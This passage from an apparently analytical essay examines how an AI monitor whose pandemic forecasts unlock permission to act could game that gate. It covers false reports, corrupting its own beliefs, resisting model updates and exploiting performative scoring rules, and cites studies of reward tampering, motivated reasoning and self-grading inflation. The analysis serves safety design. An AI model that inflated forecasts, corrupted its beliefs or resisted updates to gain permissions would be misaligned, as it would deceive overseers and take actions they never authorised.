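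The designers could also ask the AI separately for the probability and for how much worse a missed pandemic is than a false alarm. Closing the links at a probability of 0.12 makes sense only if a missed pandemic is more than about 7.3 times as bad. The monitor that undercounts lost trade uses a ratio of 19 to one, so an honest answer would reveal that it disagrees with the designers. An AI determined to open the gate could still give a false probability, so asking separately mainly helps an AI that is trying to be honest.

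## When an AI gains by corrupting its own belief

If overseers distrust the pandemic monitor's reports and can read its belief perfectly, they could connect the gate to the belief instead. The monitor could then no longer open the gate with a false report, but it could still open it by coming to believe 0.20. It would have to use the wrong number in its other decisions too, so whether it gains depends on how much worse those decisions become.

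The closest existing theory concerns *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that calculates its reward.

### Changing the rule or its inputs

A reward process includes a program that calculates the reward and the information that the program receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program, or the feedback that people use to update it, in a way that breaks the conditions its designers relied on. In *input tampering*, the agent changes how the information relates to the facts, beyond what the designers intended.

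They illustrate both in a small grid world, where an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. In one version, the agent can step on a tile that changes the reward for each rock from −1 to +1, the same as for a diamond. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by stepping on the tile and collecting both. In another version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It covers its whole view, walks to the goal area and earns the reward for diamonds that aren't there.

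A gate is also a rule with inputs, so the monitor could tamper with it in the same two ways. It could change the rule by editing the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10, or by pressing officials to lower it. It could also change the input, which is its report, its belief or the evidence behind a separate estimate, depending on the gate's design.

An agent usually gains less by tampering with a gate than by tampering with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI able to overwrite its own reward could collect the maximum forever without completing any task. It would then have a strong reason to avoid being switched off. A monitor that opens a gate gains only the value of the permission, which may be nothing if its reward matches the designers' accounting.

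### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and the world that lets the agent replace its observations with anything it chooses, and asked which kinds of ideal agent would use it.

An agent that receives its reward as part of its observations would set the reward to its maximum of 1. Suppose it isn't sure that the box exists but gives it a probability P, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without the box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

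P > 1/(2 − r)

With r at 0.5, that means once it is two-thirds sure.

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions also uses the box, feeding itself a sequence so simple that it can always predict the next item. A monitor rewarded for accurately predicting the case counts in its own data feed could similarly make the feed show the same count every week. Overseers would need to score its predictions against a record it cannot alter.

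Only one of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare avoids relying on the box. Its goal is to gain knowledge, which comes from observations it cannot yet predict, so it can learn little from a box that it programs itself. But a monitor with that goal might let an unusual outbreak run its course because it would learn more.

Ring and Orseau also point out that the reward-seeking agent can replace its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still observe the world, while the prediction-seeking agent has to give that up. Similarly, if the gate uses the monitor's report, the monitor can change that one number and keep planning with its correct estimate of 0.12, but if the gate uses the monitor's belief, the monitor has to give up the correct estimate.

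### Rewards based on beliefs

One remedy for input tampering is a *belief-based reward*, which is calculated from what the agent believes about the world rather than from what its sensors show. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard. The agent has a *predictive model*, which forms this belief from the agent's past observations and actions and uses it to predict what the agent will observe next.

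In the grid world, the agent can later clear the pictures from its lens. A model trained to predict future observations therefore does better if it tracks the real diamonds, even while the pictures hide them. Taping up pictures earns the agent no reward, because the reward depends on the model's belief about the real diamonds.

Researchers have already calculated rewards from a language model's beliefs. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the reward after each turn is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities for the right answer. A rise from 0.12 to 0.20 gives a reward of about 0.51, and a fall back to 0.12 gives about -0.51. This encourages the model to gather useful information because the trainers know the right answer. But nobody knows in advance whether a cluster will become a pandemic, so a reward for any rise in that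 probability would encourage the monitor to inflate its estimate.

A belief-based reward also depends on how the predictive model represents its beliefs. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second but kept its reward function, the reward would encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent has an incentive to influence its own predictive model, and find that this depends on how the agent plans.

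According to Claim 8, an agent that expects a new model to change its later decisions may want to preserve its current one, because its future self would then keep pursuing its present objective. A monitor like this might resist a software update even if the update would make its forecasts more accurate.

Other agents plan as though they will use their present model to choose all their future actions. According to Claim 9, such an agent has no incentive to influence its predictive model, so it won't corrupt the model or stop people from updating it. This looks like what the monitor's designers want.

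Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues warn that their assumptions may not fully hold in practice. They mention that an agent might change its reward function, if others can see it, to convince them that it will cooperate.

### A gate that uses the belief directly

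A gate connected to the monitor's belief breaks the privacy assumption. The belief now opens the gate by itself, before the monitor has taken any action. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss gates, so this is an inference from their assumption and not a result they prove. In a causal diagram, the gate adds a path that was missing before:

earlier action → predictive model → belief → gate → effective action → outcome → reward

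The earlier action could be anything that changes the model, such as giving more weight to a pathogen simulation that predicts fast spread. The incentive also requires that the monitor can change its model and benefits from the open gate.

Claim 9 no longer protects against corruption here. A monitor might plan as though it will choose all its future actions using its present model. It can still predict that a corrupted model would open the gate, because the gate responds to its future belief. But it assumes that it will keep making decisions with the correct 0.12, so it overlooks the harm that the false belief will do to those decisions and sees no downside to corruption. A monitor that anticipates changes in its behaviour would count that harm, although it might corrupt its belief anyway.

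When the gate uses a report that the monitor chooses freely, the monitor's belief affects the gate only through that report. The monitor is then better off lying than corrupting its belief, because it still knows the truth. Connecting the gate directly to the belief removes the incentive to lie but creates an incentive to corrupt the belief. The same change happens to a lesser degree if officials accept a report only when an internal measurement of the belief agrees with it, since the belief then affects the gate through the measurement.

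Connecting the gate to a number inside the AI that usually matches its belief doesn't avoid the problem if the AI can raise that number and still plan with 0.12. In that case the number is only a less visible report, not the AI's belief, and the AI can falsify it without harming its own decisions.

### What a false belief costs

False beliefs can be dangerous to the agent that holds them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The monitor's error is much milder. A false belief harms the monitor only when it changes the monitor's decision.

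Suppose the monitor can buy a stock of medicine without anyone's permission. The medicine costs 1 unit and will prevent L units of harm if a pandemic occurs. If the monitor believes a pandemic has probability p, the medicine is worth buying when pL is more than 1. Suppose an open gate is also worth 1 unit, so G = 1.

| Harm prevented in a pandemic | Expected benefit at 0.12 | Expected benefit at 0.20 | Effect of the false belief | Cost of the false belief |
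|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 20 | 2.40 | 4.00 | none; it buys either way | 0 |
| L = 6 | 0.72 | 1.20 | it buys when it should not | 0.28 |

When L is 20, the monitor loses nothing by corrupting its belief. When L is 6, it gives up 1 unit to prevent an expected 0.72 units of harm, a loss of 0.28. The gate is worth 1 unit to it, so its net gain is still 0.72. Adding an accuracy reward with a weight of 100 would reduce that gain by 0.64 units, to 0.08.

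A single purchase costing 1 unit can never deter the AI. The false belief changes the decision only if L is above 5, and the loss is then less than 0.40 units. A larger decision could deter it. If the medicine cost 5 units and prevented a loss of 26, buying it at a true probability of 0.12 would lose 1.88 units, which is more than the gate is worth.

In practice, the monitor would make many decisions with the same belief. Suppose each one becomes worthwhile at a different probability, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the decisions together could prevent H units of harm in a pandemic, a false belief b costs the monitor, on average,

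H(b − p)²/2

This is the Brier penalty with an accuracy weight of H/2, so having to act on a belief works like a reward for accuracy. For a shift from 0.12 to 0.20, the loss is 0.0032H. The decisions would need about 313 units of harm at stake to outweigh a gain of 1. They would need nearly 2,200, or the harm of about 22 pandemics, to outweigh the gain of 7 for the monitor that undercounts lost trade. A monitor that does little except watch for outbreaks and close links will not have that much at stake elsewhere.

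The AI won't notice the loss afterwards. Once it believes the estimate of 0.20, buying the medicine with L at 6 looks like a gain of 0.20 units, so it has no reason to return to the old belief, even when the gate no longer matters. A careful planner could arrange in advance for its model to revert once the gate had opened, so that the false belief affected only the decisions made in between.

### Inflated beliefs that nobody chose

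The calculation above describes an AI that weighs the gain against the loss and then decides to change its own model. To do this, the AI must understand itself well and have some way to make the change. Training can produce the same false belief in a system that has neither.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Suppose the monitor writes 16 analyses of a cluster whose evidence supports an estimate of 0.12. By chance, three of them rely on an alarming simulation and arrive at 0.20. If only those three open the gate and earn reward, training will make the monitor more likely to rely on such simulations. After enough rounds, most of its analyses may arrive at 0.20, even though it never compared the value of opening the gate with the downside of being wrong.

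Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, showed that reinforcement learning can bias reasoning in this way. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The others rewarded it for consistently favouring one kind of option, such as an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and they trained it to imitate the best and avoid the worst. They went through the training prompts ten times in this way.

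Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models written principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify what they had learned to do. One model, asked to choose the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how biased the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand and matched Gemini's rating exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46.

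The reasoning also misled a small model that checked whether the answers followed the principles. In every setting, training increased the number of bad answers that the checker caught when it saw the answer alone but approved when it also saw the reasoning. A more capable checker made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 answers.

Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning* and distinguish it from reasoning that hides what a model really thinks. A model can faithfully write down thoughts that are biased towards a conclusion. Belief corruption would look much the same, with a sincere argument that leads to 0.20.

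However, their experiment is only indirect evidence for it. The models justified choices rather than estimating probabilities, and Howe and Carroll did not measure whether the models' beliefs had changed. They ran each experiment once, on one small model. In the main version, they also asked the model for the correct answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. A stricter version improved compliance, but in most settings compliance still fell during training.

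Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a setup closer to a gate, because a number the model produced determined its reward. Two models of 7–8 billion parameters did simple tasks and graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. Any difference in the grades between these conditions was therefore due to their effect on the reward.

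Grades for summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it had no effect. The second figure may overstate ordinary overconfidence, since the outside measure compared the wording with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The difference of 0.37 between the conditions is more informative. Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, when the models judged whether a film review was positive. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity makes inflation more attractive, which is worrying for threat estimates because they are often ambiguous.

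The inflated grades could be false reports rather than false beliefs, since the experiment did not test whether the models acted on them. Training can change statements more than beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback made models assert claims much more often, especially claims to which they gave a low internal probability. But repeated misreporting may also affect self-knowledge. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents identified all their own deceptive statements before being optimised for deception. Afterwards, they often classified their fabrications as true, though that classification could itself be dishonest.

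#### Changes to a model's own probabilities

Some experiments reward a language model for the certainty of its internal probabilities, so the reward rises only if those probabilities change, not just what the model states. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards with others based on agreement among a model's own answers, and found that all of them strengthen the preferences the model already has. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, rewarding agreement pushes it towards A whether or not A is correct. Performance improved at first and later collapsed, at a time that depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

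Rewarding a model for certainty can severely reduce its accuracy. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on two small models in which certainty rose while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models rewarded for certainty cut their responses from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 700–1,050 within 100 training steps, because shorter responses scored as more certain. With a standard training method, responses were about 5,300 tokens long. Although these rewards favour certainty about any conclusion and a gate would favour a particular one, the results show that training can push a model's probabilities away from the facts.

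A model can learn from its own output without distorting its beliefs. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) explains that if a model trains on an exact random sample of its own answers, the expected change is zero. In a test with a single pass over such samples, the model's uncertainty stayed level for five rounds. Selecting the model's most confident answers made overconfidence worse, although the researchers ran that test only once. The estimates of a monitor that retrained on all its past estimates might therefore stay roughly the same, while those of a monitor that retrained only on the estimates that had opened the gate would drift upwards.

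Even rewarding a model for accuracy can have side effects. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites improvements of 5–10% in Brier scores from training on real outcomes, but warns that prolonged training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that rewarding a forecast against a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened. For example, a monitor trained on a disease cluster that became a pandemic might learn to treat every detail of that cluster as a warning sign. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model stayed calibrated across seven benchmarks when trained on examples, but became overconfident when trained with rewards.

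Ordinary training can also skew a model's estimates towards success or failure without any gate. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. A model that gives 70% and 40% is too optimistic by 10 points, because the two should add up to 100%. The study compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. This training moved all five Qwen models towards pessimism, by 6 to 16 points, and all four Llama models towards optimism, by 15 to 41 points. When the question stated the probability, models repeated it correctly.

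Cho and Koshiyama had no true probabilities to compare with the answers, so their method measures inconsistency, not error. A monitor that had fully accepted a probability of 0.20 would give 0.80 for the opposite outcome and pass the test. Their result still shows that overseers cannot attribute every distorted estimate to the gate, which is another reason to compare the monitor with a copy trained without the gate.

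Another comparison could show whether the monitor is pursuing the permission or repeating a habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes changing what a model believes its grader rewards, then checking whether its behaviour changes to match. For the monitor, this would be like reversing the gate, except that overseers would change only what a copy of the monitor believes about the gate.

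### Freezing the predictive model

Everitt and colleagues point out that a predictive model can change through tampering or through further training. Designers could prevent both by *freezing* the model, so that its estimates respond to new evidence but the way it interprets evidence stays the same. This removes the arrow from the monitor's actions to its predictive model. The monitor could still raise its estimate from 0.12 to 0.25 as cases increased, but it could not learn to give more weight to an alarming simulation.

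Freezing the model would also stop it from learning anything else about how to interpret evidence. Suppose it learned from older pathogens, for which 12 in 100 clusters with evidence like this led to a pandemic. A new pathogen spreads before symptoms appear, and the true figure is 30 in 100. The frozen monitor still estimates 0.12, so the gate stays shut and blocks the closure. By the designers' accounting, that loses 10 units per cluster, since closure would cost 20 units and prevent an expected 30. A corrupted belief that opens the gate at a true probability of 0.12 loses 8 units. Freezing therefore breaks even if it prevents five wrong closures for every four necessary ones it blocks.

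The situation is worse if no evidence can move the frozen model's estimate across the threshold. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI that decides whether to deceive based on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. If every probability it can believe is too low to make honesty worthwhile, it will deceive whatever it experiences. Similarly, a frozen monitor's gate would never open if no evidence could raise its estimate above 0.18, and would never close if no evidence could lower it below 0.22.

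Designers could limit the damage by replacing the frozen model at intervals. People would retrain a copy, test it on past clusters and install it if it did better. With an update every three months, the monitor might misread a new pathogen for most of that time, and by the next update it could be too late for closing the links to help. The monitor could also influence the update through the data it collects. If it anticipates changes in its own behaviour, Claim 8 suggests that it might prefer data that make an update seem unnecessary.

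They could also freeze only the copy of the model that controls the gate and let the monitor keep learning on a separate copy. The gate would then no longer depend on the monitor's current belief, so the monitor would gain nothing by corrupting it. But the two copies' estimates would diverge. The monitor might correctly arrive at an estimate of 0.30 while the frozen copy still gave 0.12 and kept the gate shut.

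Freezing a model does not remove a bias it already has. Howe and Carroll's models showed motivated reasoning in tests after training, when their parameters were no longer changing. Designers would therefore have to train and freeze the forecaster before connecting its estimates to the gate.

Even a frozen language model's estimates vary with the wording of the question and from one run to the next, so another part of the system could rerun the forecaster until it gives 0.20. Designers would have to fix the prompt and the number of runs as well as the parameters. They would also have to control the evidence, because a planner that keeps learning could find out which hospital's reports raise the forecaster's estimates most and send those first.

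## Why accuracy scores can reward inflation once a forecast unlocks action

The accuracy penalties calculated earlier assumed that opening the gate doesn't affect whether a pandemic occurs. That assumption suited a monitor on an island, whose closures protected the islanders but didn't affect the outbreak elsewhere. A monitor at the source of an outbreak, however, might stop the pandemic by closing the links. Its report then changes the probability of the event it predicts, which makes the report a *performative forecast*. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win an election, which may lead some of that candidate's voters to stay home and make the race closer.

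### How the Brier score comes to reward a false report

Suppose that closing the links cuts the probability of a pandemic to 0.01, and that the monitor closes them whenever the gate is open. Let q be the probability of a pandemic once the report has had its effect. The expected Brier loss still has two parts, one for the uncertainty of the outcome and one for the error in the report:

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

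On the island, q equaled the monitor's belief no matter what it reported, so only the second part depended on the report, but now both parts do. With a belief of 0.12, the two reports compare as follows.

| Report | Gate | q | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | shut | 0.12 | 0.1056 | 0 | 0.1056 |
| 0.20 | open | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0361 | 0.0460 |

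The false report is wrong by 0.19, but its loss is less than half the honest report's because the monitor made the outcome easier to predict by opening the gate.

With an accuracy weight λ of 100, inflating the estimate now gains the monitor 5.96 units, whereas on the island it lost 0.64. A monitor rewarded only for accuracy would therefore inflate, even with no interest in authority. Raising λ helped on the island but makes matters worse here. Suppose the monitor also counts harm and trade exactly as its designers do. At a belief of 0.12, closing the links averts an expected 11 units of harm but loses 20 units of trade, so leaving them open is better by 9 units. That difference is enough to keep the monitor honest when λ is 100. Once λ passes about 151, the accuracy reward outweighs the 9 units, and the monitor closes the links to improve its score even though it started with the right values.

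The reports also become almost useless, because overseers who receive a report of 0.20 couldn't tell a minor cluster from a near-certain pandemic. If closing the links always leaves a pandemic probability of 0.01, a monitor rewarded only for accuracy will report exactly 0.20 for every belief above about 0.048. At a belief of 0.90, for example, reporting 0.90 would lose about 0.80, because opening the gate makes a pandemic very unlikely. Reporting 0.20 also opens the gate but loses only 0.046.

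### Dangers with no accurate forecast

At a belief of 0.12 the monitor can give an accurate forecast, even if it scores badly, but at 0.30 it can't. Any report of 0.20 or more opens the gate, which cuts the probability to 0.01 and makes the report far too high. Any lower report leaves the gate shut and the probability at 0.30, so it is too low. A forecast that makes itself wrong in this way is *self-defeating*.

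In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the forecast's own effect into account. The monitor has a fixed point when its belief is below 0.20, but not when its belief is higher. It therefore has no single accurate number to report for a cluster of the kind the designers built the gate for.

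The designers can score a forecast only against what happens, which depends on the gate. So even if they want the probability assuming the gate stays shut, the right answer, 0.30, loses 0.094, about twice as much as a report of 0.20.

An accurate forecast becomes possible again if permissions rise gradually with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability it produces, always exists if that probability responds continuously to the forecast. Suppose the monitor may close no links at a report of 0.15, all of them at 0.25, and a proportionate share in between, and that protection rises in step with the share closed. If the monitor believes the probability is 0.30 with no links closed, a report of about 0.188 lets it close 38% of them, which lowers the probability to about 0.188. This accurate report has an expected loss of about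 0.153. A report of 0.25 is far too high, because closing every link lowers the probability to 0.01, but its expected loss is only 0.0675.

This failure extends beyond the Brier score and beyond gates. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases where the only accurate forecast does not score best, even where the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also prove that if the relationship between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, an accurate forecast that leaves any doubt about the outcome will almost never score best.

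A small misreport loses very little accuracy but can make the outcome noticeably easier to predict. Suppose alarming reports cause people to flee the affected city and carry the infection with them, so that each extra point in the report adds a fifth of a point to the probability of a pandemic. An honest report of 0.12 matches the resulting probability. If the monitor reports 0.11 instead, the probability falls to 0.118. The error adds only about 0.00006 to the monitor's loss, while the loss from uncertainty falls by about 0.0015. Further reductions also improve the score, and the best-scoring report is 0, even though the probability of a pandemic is then still 0.096.

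In this case the score rewards understatement, because a lower report makes a pandemic less likely. When a high forecast unlocks protective action, a higher report makes a pandemic less likely, so the score rewards inflation. The score rewards whichever report makes the outcome more certain, so the direction of the distortion depends on what people or machines do with the forecast.

Audits reduce the problem but don't remove it. Chan adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. In the example of the fleeing city, an expected penalty of five times the squared distance raises the best report from 0 to about 0.106. Chan proves that, under any strictly proper score, no finite penalty of this kind makes honest reporting optimal unless the original probability is exactly 0.5. The penalty for a very small misreport is nearly zero, so some distortion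 still leaves the forecaster better off. As Chan acknowledges, the audit also requires someone else to know the original probability well enough to judge the report.

For a two-outcome forecast scored by the Brier rule, Oesterheld and colleagues find that the error can reach half the strength of the forecast's influence. If raising the report by one percentage point moves the actual probability by a fifth of a point, the report can be wrong by as much as 0.10. In their simulations of 948 random settings with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the reported and actual sets of probabilities was also 0.10. These were toy settings with simple linear responses. A threshold gate is a more severe case, because a tiny change in the report can move the probability from 0.30 to 0.01.

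Some situations have several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast makes a run sound likely. In their model, forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 are all accurate because each produces the probability it states. The forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 have the same Brier loss, 0.09, so accuracy alone gives the AI no reason to prefer 0.10, under which the bank probably survives.

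### Two forecasts, one of them never tested

A natural repair is to ask the monitor for both the probability of a pandemic if the links stay open and the probability if they close. For the cluster at 0.30, these are 0.30 and 0.01, and both are right whatever the gate does. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified Covid-19 example in which a forecast above 0.5 triggers social distancing that keeps cases low, while a lower forecast lets them rise. No single forecast is accurate in this example, but separate forecasts for each policy can be.

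The repair works only if the report affects the outcome through the gate alone. If a report of 0.30 leaked and travellers cancelled their trips, the probability with the links open would fall, and the first number would again depend on the report. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that designers who know only the causal graph cannot count on an accurate conditional forecast unless its conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

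Suppose nothing leaks, and the gate opens when the first number is at least 0.20. The monitor believes the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.01. If it reports both honestly, the links stay open and it loses 0.1056 on the first number. If it reports 0.20 and 0.01, the links close, so the designers can score only the second number. That number is accurate, and the monitor loses 0.0099.

With λ at 100, inflation now earns the monitor 9.57 units, compared with 5.96 when there was a single forecast. Inflating a single forecast lowered the monitor's accuracy score, but here the exaggeration doesn't, and the monitor could report 0.90 for the same score. If accuracy is its only reward, it gains by opening the gate at any belief between 0.01 and 0.20.

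*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains why designers cannot also score forecasts for the actions they didn't take. The outcomes of those actions are never observed, so a strictly proper score has nothing to compare the forecasts with. When a monitor's threat estimate unlocks action, this favours inflation, because an inflated estimate can trigger the action and prevent anyone from observing what would have happened without it.

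Boeken and colleagues give an everyday example with the same structure. Traffic on Route A is hard to predict, so a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam there. Every driver then takes Route B, so nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear, and the forecaster earns a good score for Route B, where traffic is easy to predict.

The numerical version comes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), and Boeken and colleagues give an adapted form of it. Someone must choose between two actions and will take the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.50 and 0.25. An honest forecaster reports both, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.20 and 0.25, the decision-maker takes the worse action, and the loss is

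0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19

The forecaster has improved its score by overstating the better action's risk of failure as 0.80 instead of 0.50. This has halved the decision-maker's chance of success, but the forecast for the action taken is perfectly accurate, so comparing past forecasts with outcomes would not reveal the exaggeration.

The same incentive can keep a gate shut when it ought to open. Suppose the links may close only if the monitor's two estimates imply that closure would cut the probability of a pandemic by at least 0.20. For one cluster, the true probabilities are 0.90 with the links open and 0.50 with them closed. If the monitor reports these honestly, the gate opens, the links close, and its expected loss is 0.25, because a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. If it claims that closure would make no difference, the gate stays shut and its expected loss is only 0.09.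 A monitor rewarded only for accuracy would therefore deny that closure works, leaving the probability of a pandemic at 0.90 instead of 0.50.

### What no score can do

Othman and Sandholm proved that when the forecasts alone determine the action, no score, Brier or otherwise, can make the truth about the untaken action strictly the best report. Suppose two clusters both have a 0.01 probability of causing a pandemic if the links close, but probabilities of 0.25 and 0.60 if the links stay open. In both cases an honest monitor opens the gate and the links close. The designers then observe the same pandemic rate for both clusters, one in a hundred, so a score that favoured reporting 0.25 for the first would also favour it for the second, where the true figure is 0.60.

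This leaves open whether a score can at least secure an accurate forecast for the action that is taken. Boeken and colleagues address that question in their Theorem 2, which concerns ordinary scores applied to the forecast for the chosen action. It has three conditions:

1. Once the action is fixed, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome.
2. Either the forecast determines the action completely, or every action keeps some chance of being chosen whatever the forecast. The designers assume nothing else about how forecasts lead to actions.
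3. There is an easy outcome and a hard one such that some wrong forecast of the easy outcome scores better than a perfect forecast of the hard one, though worse than a perfect forecast of the easy one.

Under these conditions, the score will reward a wrong forecast for the chosen action in at least one possible system.

The proof constructs such a system, which takes the easy action only if it is given a particular false statement about that action. For the monitor, this could be a gate that permits closure only if the monitor puts the probability after closure at exactly 0.05. The true probability is 0.01 after closure and 0.12 without it. An honest monitor doesn't get permission and loses 0.1056. A monitor that says 0.05 gets permission and loses 0.0115, of which 0.0099 comes from uncertainty and 0.0016 from the error. Where the action is partly random, the false statement only makes the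 easy action more likely, but the proof sets the probabilities so that lying still gives a lower expected loss.

No sensible designer would build that gate. The theorem rules out a score that works without any knowledge of how forecasts lead to actions, but it doesn't imply that every gate rewards lies about the branch that gets scored. Designers who control the gate have that knowledge, and several schemes use it. Other schemes change the set-up. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), for example, has forecasters compete. The unscored branch is the more practical worry, because the problem arises even at a reasonable gate.

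### Threats that resolve late or never

All these calculations assume that someone eventually observes the outcome and scores the forecast against it. This may not happen for the gravest threats. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes risks to humanity's survival as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

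Delay weakens the accuracy reward even when the gate has no effect on the outcome. Suppose an open gate is worth 1 unit to the monitor today, the accuracy weight is 100, and the score arrives in 20 years. If the monitor discounts the reward by 10% for each year of delay, a weight of 100 is worth about 12 today. On the island, where the score arrived at once, the monitor inflated its report only when its belief was above 0.10. With the delay, it would report 0.20 even for a threat it thought impossible, because the discounted penalty would be about 0.49 units, less than the 1 unit it gains from the open gate.

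If a catastrophe would leave nobody to score the forecast, scoring can instead reward the monitor for understating the threat. The monitor then loses points only when the catastrophe does not happen, so its expected loss is (1 − p)r², and reporting 0 minimizes that loss whatever it believes. With λ at 100, a monitor that gains 1 unit from an open gate would report 0 for any belief below 0.75, while one that gains 7 units would report 0.20 at every belief.

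Scoring open-ended forecasts can also reward inflation. If the question is whether a pathogen will *ever* cause a pandemic, it can only resolve to yes, because a pandemic could always come later. If designers score only resolved questions, the monitor therefore gets its best score by always reporting a probability of 1. Setting a deadline solves this, but a deadline far enough away to be useful delays the scoring.

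### How two scores treat small probabilities

The choice of score also matters for rare threats. The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster that gave a pandemic a probability of 0.12 gets ln 0.12 if one occurs and ln 0.88 if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but it measures errors differently.

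The Brier score depends on the absolute size of an error. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. If the true probability is 0.001, forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0019 get the same Brier penalty on average. Under the logarithmic score, the underestimate loses about five times as much as the overestimate, because it is wrong by a factor of ten.

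Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens one time in ten. A forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 0.25, with an average loss of 0.1000 compared with 0.1125. Jewson regards the forecast of 0 as a disaster, since it rules out something that happens fairly often, and recommends abandoning the Brier score. But both forecasts are wrong, and an honest forecast of 0.10 beats them, so a forecaster that knows the true probability has no reason to report 0. The problem is more serious for designers who must choose between imperfect forecasting models.

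*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that, for any event with a probability below a half, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Its example is a probability of 0.001, comparable to the estimate for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck the city. At that probability, a forecast of 0 loses only a millionth of a point more on average than the correct forecast. Even multiplied by a λ of 100, that penalty gives a forecaster very little reason to keep track of a rare danger.

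The logarithmic score gives a forecast of 0 an infinite penalty if the event occurs. Serafini and colleagues suggest that this may suit systems that raise an alarm at a threshold, where false certainty can lead to deaths. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also favours the logarithmic score for rare events, because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. But a few surprising outcomes can dominate a forecaster's record.

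The logarithmic score, though, gives its heaviest penalties for dismissing a threat, while a gated AI has an incentive to exaggerate one. Reporting 0.20 for a threat that cannot happen loses only about 0.22. An inflated report that unlocks action can also still score better than an honest one. If closure cuts the probability to 0.01, an honest report of 0.12 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.367, and a false report of 0.20 has one of 0.237. A monitor rewarded only by this score would inflate any belief between about 0.064 and 0.20, a slightly narrower range than under the Brier score.

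## Scoring schemes that restore honest forecasts, and what they require

When a high estimate permits action, an ordinary accuracy score can reward the pandemic monitor for inflating its estimate. Designers can change the score, the rule for granting permission or the number of forecasters so that honest reports score best again. But each change requires something a health authority may not have, such as many similar cases or an exact account of its costs. Most of these changes also don't address what the monitor gains from the permission itself.

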